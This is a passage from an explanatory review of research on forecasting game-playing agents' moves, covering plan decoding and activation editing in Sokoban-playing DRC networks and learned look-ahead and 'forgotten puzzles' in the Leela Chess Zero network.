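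| Misreported position | The board showed the agent up to one step from its true position | The agent disappeared completely |

The agent fades because the world model predicts one image for each step. When the agent could be on any of several squares, that image shows a faint agent rather than a clear one on a single square.

Random pauses make an agent's actions harder to forecast, even with perfect knowledge of the agent. Suppose a greedy agent without memory is following a route that turns at every step. If a move fails, the board stays the same, so the agent tries that move again and all its later moves come one step late. The original forecast is right only if the current move and the next four all succeed, which happens 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the time. In a long, straight corridor, pauses don't affect the forecast because the agent keeps trying to move in the same direction.

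Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans than when they came from simulating DRC and IMPALA. This fits Chung and colleagues' view that a search can tolerate inaccurate images, while a simulated agent has to choose its moves from them. According to the slides, MuZero and Thinker had also learned to play with their faulty world models, while DRC and IMPALA had never encountered one.

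Another reason may be that a planner acts on its plan even when the plan is mistaken. If MuZero's world model allows boxes to pass through walls, MuZero may plan to push a box through a wall and then try to do it, so the plan still correctly forecasts what MuZero will attempt. The same error in a world model used to simulate DRC makes the forecast wrong, because DRC itself sees the true board and never uses that model.

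The comparison is also uneven because shrinking the world model changed how MuZero and Thinker played, while DRC and IMPALA played about as well as before. The change in accuracy for the planners therefore reflects both a worse plan and a different agent. Training was expensive, so Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind for each setting. They repeated the test with three forecasters, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between agents of the same kind. When the board showed the agent in the wrong position, all four agents played badly, so those results apply to agents that had not learned the game well.

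Plans predicted events more accurately in some cases, and simulations did in others. Chung and colleagues suspect that the faulty models often got the event itself wrong, so knowing the agent's actions was not enough. For example, suppose an agent is certain to head for the blue square, but random pauses mean that each move has only a 75% chance of succeeding. If the square is three moves away, the agent has a 90% chance of reaching it within five steps. If it is five moves away, the chance is only 24%. A forecast of the agent's intended route can be equally good in both cases, even though the event is likely in one and unlikely in the other.

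### One game and four algorithms

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game and four algorithms. The agents had no opponent and were all greedy. An agent that sampled its moves would depart from its plans more often, and an agent with an opponent would have to guess the opponent's replies before it could plan its own later moves. We should therefore not expect the improvement from 40% to 87% in a game like Splendor.

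Differences in skill also make the four agents hard to compare. If a greedy agent without memory returns to an earlier position, it will repeat the same moves until time runs out. In Bush and colleagues' test data, levels lasted an average of 26 steps, but an unsolved level can last about 120. If an agent solves half its levels in 26 steps each and fails the rest after 120, 82% of its recorded steps come from failures. Many of these steps could belong to short loops, which may be easier to predict than successful play. Chung and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for solved and unsolved levels, so differences between agents may partly reflect how often each one got stuck.

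It is also less certain than it was in 2024 that Chung and colleagues' IMPALA agent doesn't plan. Bush and colleagues trained a different convolutional network with IMPALA for 250 million steps and found preliminary evidence that it planned. Chung and colleagues' agent trained for a tenth as long and may not have planned, but IMPALA doesn't seem to prevent planning.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison in another game, but robotics researchers face a similar choice. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), monitors that use a robot policy's activations can detect a coming failure before it is visible. One such probe flags steps within 15 steps of a failure. But these monitors must be refitted for each new policy, while monitors that observe only the robot's behavior work across policies. The Sokoban forecasters had the same drawback,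 since Chung and colleagues trained new ones for each agent.

Simulation can also take far more computation than it did in Sokoban, where a forecast required only five steps of a small network and its world model. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* discusses methods that repeatedly rerun a language model to study its reasoning. These methods need dozens to hundreds of new runs for each input, and each run takes thousands of passes through the network, which is too much computation for decisions about individual queries.

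## How a network without a planner stores its future moves

DRC networks, the implicit planners in Chung and colleagues' comparison, store their future moves as a kind of map laid over the board. Researchers can read this map and, in many positions, edit it to make the agent take a different route.

### Why DRC looked like a planner

Each of DRC's three recurrent layers keeps a grid of numbers in the same shape as the board. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, each layer holds 32 numbers for every square. A *channel* is the part of a layer's grid that contains one of these numbers for each square, so the three layers have 96 channels. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. Information therefore spreads one square at a time, except for a rough summary of the whole board that reaches every square at once. The network makes three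 passes per move, which lets information spread further.

DRC has no built-in search, so *An investigation of model-free planning* judged planning by its effects. An agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and perform better when given more time to compute.

DRC passed all three tests. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 34% for an earlier agent with a world model. When DRC trained on 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one pass. Making the agent stand still for a few steps at the start of a level raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help a simpler recurrent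 network that had no grid.

These results suggest planning, but a network with very good rules of thumb might also generalize well, and extra passes might help it apply those rules. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for the plan itself. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

### Two facts about every square

A Sokoban move affects only the squares next to the player, so Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. They chose two:

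- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and "never". An invented level with one box shows how they describe a route:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | | | | |
| **3** | player | box | | |
| **2** | | | wall | |
| **1** | | | wall | target |

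The agent can solve this level by moving right, right, up, right, down, down. The first two moves push the box to d3, the next two take the agent around to d4, and the last two push the box down to the target. The labels at the start are:

| Square | Agent next enters from | Agent next pushes a box |
|---|---|---|
| b3 | the left | right |
| c3 | the left | right |
| c4 | below | never |
| d4 | the left | never |
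| d3 | above | down |
| d2 | above | down |
| All others | never | never |

As with the Splendor purchases, researchers can fill in the labels only after the game, by looking at what the agent went on to do. Together, the labels form an incomplete map of the rest of the game, because each square's label covers only the agent's next visit. If the agent will cross a square twice in different directions, the second crossing doesn't appear on the map until the first is over.

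### Reading the map with 160 numbers

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these labels from the network's activations. Their smallest probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. It gives each label k the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where g is the list of 32 activations and $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights for that label. The prediction is the label with the highest score. Five labels with 32 weights each make 160 parameters. The same 160 serve every square, so the probe cannot take account of where the square is or what surrounds it.

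The training data came from 3,000 episodes, or about 107,000 positions, and the test data from 1,000 episodes on other levels. The researchers trained matching probes on the raw board, which describes each square with seven numbers that indicate whether it holds a wall, a box, a target and so on. The table gives macro F1 scores for the middle layer, averaged from the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each label:

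| Prediction | Area the probe receives | From activations | From the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent enters from | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Where the agent enters from | 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Where a box goes next | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Where a box goes next | 3×3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is very weak because knowing that one square is empty isn't enough to plot a route. The 3×3 comparison is more informative. Adding the eight neighbours doubles the baseline's score but hardly helps the probes that read activations, so the activations at the square itself must already contain the relevant information. Probes larger than 3×3 showed the same pattern.

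The baseline tests whether a probe this simple could compute the answer from the board. The probe could not, so the network must have computed it. The baseline does not test whether the board contains the answer, and a more powerful forecaster might find it there.

Training history supports this reading. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million training steps and trained new probes on each copy. The copies all had the same architecture and received the same kind of board, but the probes became much more accurate early in training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its final layer represented the two facts well.

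### The map improves while the agent waits

If the network builds its plan step by step, the map should become more accurate with time even when the board doesn't change. To test this, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The F1 scores of the decoded map rose over those passes in all three layers. The agent received no new information during the wait, so the improvement came from computation alone.

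A set of handmade levels showed that the agent used the waiting time to extend its planned route. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. Another box stands next to a target at the entrance. Pushing that box onto its target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor for good. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. In the decoded maps, the agent's route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the agent dropped its plan to push the box there.

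Other decoded maps show routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. If the map sends two boxes to the same target, the network usually reroutes one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the route changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept the old route. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a bidirectional search that works on many routes in parallel. They based this description on levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, so it does not show how often the process works this neatly.

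Forecasts from a decoded plan are least reliable at the first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a DRC agent sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps. The F1 score of the decoded box plan was 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere. Making the agent wait six steps before moving eliminated about 75% of the early circles. A forecaster who read only the box plan would not foresee the circles, because they move no boxes.

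### Changing the map changes the route

Even an accurate map may not guide the agent's moves. For example, the network might use it only to estimate the value of each position, which depends on the pushes that remain. To rule this out, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the map.

A forecast should be called the agent's own plan only if it passes two tests. Comparison with a raw-board baseline shows that the forecast comes from the network and not from the probe, and intervention shows that the agent acts on it. Intervention cannot replace the comparison, because almost any large disturbance to a network will change what it does.

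Bush and colleagues made their changes with the weights that the probes had learned. To make the network represent label k on a square, they added that label's weights to the square's activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option. The researchers marked the squares of the short route as "never" and set the direction on one square at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of about the same size.

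| What the researchers redirected | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's walk | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

Random vectors probably succeeded as often as they did because these levels have only two routes, so disturbing one can send the agent down the other. Their success also varied widely from one vector to the next. The trained vectors were far more reliable, and they affected more than the next move. The researchers set a direction on only one square of the long route, but maps decoded four steps later showed the rest of the route, which the network had filled in itself.

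Interventions could also improve the agent's play. The agent solved none of 200 levels with blocked-corridor traps like those above when it had no time to think. Adding a direction at the corridor entrance, as if the network had already finished planning, let the agent solve levels it had failed.

The FAR.AI researchers got much weaker results when they tested a separately trained DRC agent on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, but when they used it to send a box in a different direction, they succeeded 49% of the time on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the probe that predicted the agent's own movements, the two figures were 7% and 21%.

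Part of the difference arises because most alternative pushes on a hard level would make the puzzle unsolvable, and the agent often did not make them despite the edits. The researchers also edited only one square at a time, so the surrounding squares still held the old route. When they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better one. Because the network keeps revising its plan, a plan read from it can predict the agent's moves well even if editing that plan is a poor way to control them.

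### Channels that hold one direction each

A probe learns to use any activation that correlates with the agent's future moves, even if it doesn't affect them. For *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, FAR.AI researchers inspected all 96 channels of their DRC network by hand instead of using probes. They found that many channels each store a single direction. When a square has a high value in a "box right" channel, the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

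They then tested their labels by editing the channels in 10,000 positions and checking whether they could make the agent choose a different move:

| Type of channel | Number | What a high value on a square means | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off it in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave it in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
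| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions | Not reported |
| Next move, agent's square | 4 | The agent is there and will move in this direction now | 98.9% |
| Next move, whole board | 4 | The agent will move in this direction now | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Usually, a target is there | Not reported |
| Unexplained | 21 | No clear meaning | Not reported |

The nearly perfect scores are the least interesting, because those eight channels are the last stage before the network's output and hold only the immediate move. The box channels hold a plan, and editing them worked slightly better than using a probe, which had achieved 82.5%. The improvement was larger for the agent's own movements, from 21% to 53%. That score is still low because the test included positions where the agent was pushing a box, and the agent-movement channels only matter when it is not. All these scores cover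 a single move, so the handmade levels of Bush and colleagues remain the better test of whether a change can redirect a whole route.

Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves from about ten to 50 steps ahead. Having both lets the network store two moves for a square that the agent will use twice. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards. The short-term "right" channel holds the first push and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel holds the second push. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

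To test how much the agent depends on these stored plans, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from earlier computation and let the network recalculate them from the observation. Erasing all 59 box, agent and combined path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

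The agent thus relies heavily on plans it made earlier, although it can often rebuild enough of a plan to solve the level.

### How the network builds a route

Because each channel has a clear meaning, the researchers could also examine the weights that connect the channels and work out how a plan develops. In the invented level above, a simplified version of the process runs as follows:

1. The network starts routes at the box and the target. It activates "right" and "down" on the box's square, b3. It also activates "down" on d2, because a push down from there would put the box on the target.
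2. The routes grow. "Right" spreads from b3 to c3, and "down" spreads from b3 to b2 and b1. From the target, "down" spreads backwards from d2 to d3. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they cannot go straight on.
3. Obstacles stop them. The walls at c2 and c1 and the bottom edge of the board produce negative values, so the downward route from the box has nowhere to go.
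4. The negative values spread back along the dead end, from b1 to b2 to b3, and weaken "down" on the box's square.
5. Different directions on the same square suppress each other. "Right" is now stronger than "down" on b3 and eliminates it. The route from the box meets the route from the target at d3, and the box's plan is complete: right, right, down, down.

Other channels turn this into a plan for the agent. They shift each push to the square where the agent must stand to make it. They also find a path between pushes, which here adds the moves up and right. The next-move channels then pick out the direction on the agent's current square. After each move, the new observation erases the part of the plan the agent has carried out.

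The researchers checked two of these steps by disabling them. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally became slightly stronger and eliminated the other within a couple of moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the second test in 512 levels, at moments when a route was collapsing next to a negative value. Making the value positive stopped the collapse in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones.

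The agent usually prefers short routes, apparently because they normally connect first in this race. The researchers found no sign that the network counts steps. In one level, they started the network with two routes in its memory, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from completion. The agent took the longer one because that route reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares from completion, the agent took the shorter one. The board was the same both times, so no forecaster could have predicted both choices from the board alone.

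Whether this process counts as search depends on the definition. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defines search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The researchers could not find a stored value for each plan and tentatively concluded that the agent does not search in this sense. The later work on path channels suggests that this is because the strength of an activation partly serves as a value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the direction with the strongest activation prevails. Pieces of routes compete at each square, so the network does not need to score each complete plan.

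### Other networks and another game

This is the most detailed account of how a game-playing agent stores its future moves, but it comes mainly from one kind of network playing one game. The studies are also not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI co-authored all three papers on DRC agents' plans.

The main findings also appeared in other training runs. The FAR.AI group applied an automatic labelling method to four more DRC networks trained from different random weights. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar weights for extending routes, and most showed the same suppression between directions. In the main network, this suppression appeared after only 19 million of two billion training steps. Chung and colleagues' DRC agent may therefore have had the beginnings of a planning mechanism despite its short training.

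Bush and colleagues found similar maps in DRC networks with one layer and nine passes, and with nine layers and one pass. They also found preliminary evidence of planning in a convolutional network with 24 blocks and no memory. Its plan for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its route for the agent up to about the sixteenth, so the network may compute where the boxes should go before it computes how the agent will get to them. A network without memory has to rebuild this plan at every move.

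Even in the main network, some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting square by one, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan the agent follows, for no apparent reason. The studies report accuracy for individual squares and moves, not for whole sequences, so we can't compare their results directly with Chung and colleagues' exact-match scores.

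Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC agent to play Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. They found little evidence of the map they had found in Sokoban. Probes did better when the labels covered only the next 16 steps, but it was still unclear whether the network recorded the direction of travel through each square or only that the agent would pass through it. The agent often seemed to plan as far as a nearby target, such as a power pill, and to change large parts of its plan along the way. If so, a fixed limit of 16 steps only approximates what the network represents.

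The method therefore depends on guessing the right facts to look for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could make that guess. They asked teams of AI research agents whether a trained Sokoban-playing network forms plans. The teams had the network and the game, but no web access and no access to the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, they recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They were better at decoding future moves than at explaining how the network's plans develop or at changing those plans, and they did not discover that the network plans both forward and backward.

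The language models may have encountered the original paper during training, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings in another automated research system, AI Scientist-v2. According to Du and Chung, the less successful systems early on chose unsuitable facts to probe for, which held back all their later attempts.

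## Whether a represented plan settles the move: evidence from chess

The Sokoban networks usually made the moves they had stored. Researchers have also found stored future moves in a chess network, Leela Chess Zero. In thousands of positions, however, this network computed the winning move and then ranked another move above it. A forecast based on the plan alone would have been wrong in those positions.

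### How Leela Chess Zero works

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero does. Its policy output learns to match the share of tree-search visits each legal move received. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, the training target for that move is 75%. The value output learns from the final results of the games and gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

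At each position in its tree, the search follows the move a with the highest score

$$Q_a+c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where Q is the average value found so far below the move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of visits it has had, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. A good move with a low P can therefore wait a long time for its first visits. In normal play, Leela makes the most visited move. The studies below mostly leave out the search and treat the policy's most probable move as the network's choice. The network is strong even then. A Lichess bot that used only a slightly smaller Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600, well beyond most amateurs but below the best humans.

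The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit that would be a word or part of a word in a language model. *Chessformer* (2026) describes this design. In the version that most of the studies used, every square has its own list of 768 activations, which 15 layers update in turn. The network finally computes two vectors for each square, one for a piece leaving it (u) and one for a piece arriving (v). Leaving aside pawn promotions, the score of a move from square i to square j is

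$$\ell_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$$

The score uses only the two squares involved in the move. This suggested that researchers could look for later moves on those moves' own squares, since Leela might store them there too.

### Finding the third move before the first

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests this guess on chess puzzles. It counts each player's turn as one move, so Leela makes the first and third moves of a line and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead to the checkmate, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

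The researchers tested this by *activation patching*:

1. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the choices of a much weaker network.
2. They ran Leela on the original board and on the changed one.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
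4. They measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the destinations of the first and third moves, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

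In later layers, the destination of the first move mattered most, so the information seemed to have moved from h4 to g6. Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads. Each of Leela's heads has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues found a head in layer 12 that often linked the third move's destination to the first's. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

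Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, so that the network could not use them to compute what the rook would do there. In 60% of puzzles whose solutions ran beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move from the activations while Leela was choosing its first. The probe uses the first move's destination, t₁, and gives every square y the score

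$$h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c$$

where h is a square's list of activations, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is the predicted destination of the third move, and a second probe of the same form finds the piece that will go there. Jenner and colleagues report that they could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, although the score they plot is for the destination square. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%, so the probe was not doing most of the work itself.

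### What the 92% measures

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. They removed puzzles that were easy for the weak network, and kept only those in which Leela assigned a probability of at least 50% to each of its own moves in the winning line. The weak network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the third move did not depend on an uncertain response.

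The probe's target was the best line of play, taken from the puzzle data. Because of how the puzzles were selected, this is also the line Leela will play if it always takes its most probable move and the opponent replies as expected. In a position where Leela would make a mistake on its next turn, a perfect probe for the best line would predict a move that Leela doesn't make. For the Sokoban probes, Bush and colleagues instead labelled the boards with what the agent went on to do.

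The selection also makes the third move easy to forecast without a probe. A forecaster could run Leela for the first move, the weak network for the reply and Leela again for the third move, and the selection rules guarantee that this would be right in every puzzle. The 92% is valuable evidence that Leela represents the third move early, but we can learn little from it about whether probes are a good way to forecast Leela's play.

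Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their puzzle selection favoured sacrifices, and the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's destination had a clear effect in most types of puzzle. At the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

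The results for longer lines are also less like forecasts of Leela's own play. For the 2,200 seven-move puzzles, the stated selection rules required Leela to assign a probability of at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the fifth or seventh. Leela might therefore leave the line before the move the probe had to predict.

What Leela represents depends strongly on the position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece Leela has just moved and Leela then moves to a different square. When all three moves go to different squares, patching any single head has little effect. The same head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in layer 12 matters more in lines that do not. A forecaster who learned to read Leela's plans from sacrifices and checkmates could therefore do badly in quieter positions.

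Leela can also represent two lines at once. From more than four million puzzles, Cruz selected about 600 in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and fairly high probability to a particular continuation of each. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. The head in layer 12 carried information mostly within each line rather than between them. The head also tended to follow the best line even when Leela gave a different one more probability, so the line that is easiest to read may not be the one Leela will play.

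Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They approximated the network's components with large sets of simple features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, for example, detects a player's own pawns. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they identified up to 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. Only 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both. The overlap was 1.6% when one move was much more probable than the other and 8.4% when the two were about equally probable. The network thus seems to evaluate its candidate moves through largely separate computations, and finding the computation for one move is not enough to tell whether the network will choose it.

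### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for positions where Leela finds the right move but does not play it. They used a *logit lens*, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. They set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and used the policy output to get a move from the remaining contributions.

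The resulting players improve with depth, but not steadily. In a tournament among them, the rating was 351 before the first layer, 993 after six layers and 1082 after eleven. It then rose to 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. The top-ranked move can also change from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice ranks first in layer 6. A losing queen check then overtakes it, and a rook move leads with 52% in layer 12. The full network gives the sacrifice 88%.

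In some positions, the correct first move ranks first at some middle layer of Leela but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 of them by selecting hard puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but with this added condition. They also required that Leela be able to finish the winning line, giving more than 50% probability to each of its later moves once the earlier moves were on the board.

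The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles and starts with a check in 77%. Leela instead prefers a quiet move in 68% of them. Almost half the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by Leela.

The middle layers might pick the right move in some puzzles by luck, because they play weakly and their choice of move keeps changing. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Using a threshold based on patching random squares, the researchers detected look-ahead in 86% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for this test.

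They also tested whether the middle layers needed look-ahead to find the solution. They took 2,068 puzzles that showed look-ahead and in which the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first, then cut the link from the third move to the first in the layer-12 head. The correct move lost first place in 30% of these puzzles, compared with only 10% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links instead. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised the figure to 44%. The 30% and 44% figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. The results show that look-ahead produced many of the forgotten solutions, though simpler rules may have found some.

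The correct move usually loses its lead very late in the network. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, it still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and falls behind only during the final processing of each square.

### The plan, the predicted result and the move

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gives Leela a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela prefers. This does not directly contradict the policy output, because the policy is computed from the puzzle position and the value output evaluates positions one move later. The comparison covers only two moves, so it does not establish that the value output would choose the solution from among all legal moves.

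At the puzzle position itself, the value output does not foresee a win:

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Predicted chance of a win before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Predicted chance of a win after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Policy's probability for the correct move (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Same, at the second-to-last layer (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
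| Share of training-style search visits on the correct move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |

The low figure of 21.6% makes sense as a prediction of Leela's own results, since a position's value depends on how likely the player is to make each move. In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the solution an average probability of 16.9%. The chance of winning afterwards is about 76%, so the solution contributes roughly 13 percentage points. Other moves add another 10, and the total of 23.0% is close to the value output's direct estimate. A forecaster who used the value output would expect Leela to miss the win, while one who decoded the winning line might expect Leela to play it.

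The last row of the table reports a test of whether training taught Leela to reject these solutions. Sandmann and colleagues ran every puzzle through the search that had produced Leela's training targets. In forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and ranked that move first 99.4% of the time. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy would have learned to play the solution. The researchers think the positions probably never occurred, and that Leela applied a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where it fails.

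Search usually corrects the error when Leela plays as a complete program. The table below shows how often Leela plays the solution's first move in forgotten puzzles. In the last column, the search takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer instead of the final one.

| Limit on positions searched | Normal policy | Second-to-last layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
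| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the search is limited to one position, the program plays the policy's top move, which is by definition wrong in every forgotten puzzle. With a limit of 128 positions, it plays the solution 92% of the time. The decoded plan therefore predicts the program's move well when the program has time to search, even though it is a poor predictor of the network's move.

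### A learned preference for safe play

The quiet moves that replaced sacrifices suggested that Leela's late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which scores features of a position such as king safety and threats. For a concept c, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change its score:

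$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m)-c(s)]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent and exposed the opponent's king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to counteract this preference. They used ordinary game positions to calculate the direction in the activations that would make Leela give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way just before the final layer. They chose the strength of the push using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. On forgotten puzzles outside that set, the change recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

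This is good evidence that a preference for safety helps cause the errors, but it doesn't show that this preference alone suppressed every recovered solution. With the same change, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in the general set and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so the change must have done more than restore answers that Leela had discarded. The change may simply have made Leela more aggressive, which would help because puzzle solutions are often checks, captures or sacrifices.

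Sandmann and colleagues checked this possibility by measuring how closely 31 Stockfish concepts tracked such moves. Concepts that tracked them more closely tended to recover more puzzles, but three of the four safety concepts, including the opponent's threats, recovered more than this relationship predicted. Pushing the activations in random directions was also much less effective.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raises the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but switching off the feature that detects it there raises the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the original choice to the network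 giving too much weight to defence. They examined this position in detail as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but tested the cause in only one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which retrains a larger Leela network to play without search, suggests that deep chess networks built on square tokens generally lose good moves in their late layers. Their shared design makes this a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet shown it outside the Leela family.

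### Forecasting from a plan that may lose

The plans in forgotten puzzles can pass both tests that the Sokoban research used. A probe reads them far better from Leela than from a random network, and interfering with them changes Leela's output. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, cutting the link between the third move and the first lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%, but Leela was not going to choose that move anyway. A decoded plan can therefore show what an agent has worked out but fail to predict what it plays. To show that a plan determines the move, researchers have to check which move the agent chooses, as Bush and colleagues did when they counted only Sokoban levels that the agent solved by the new route.

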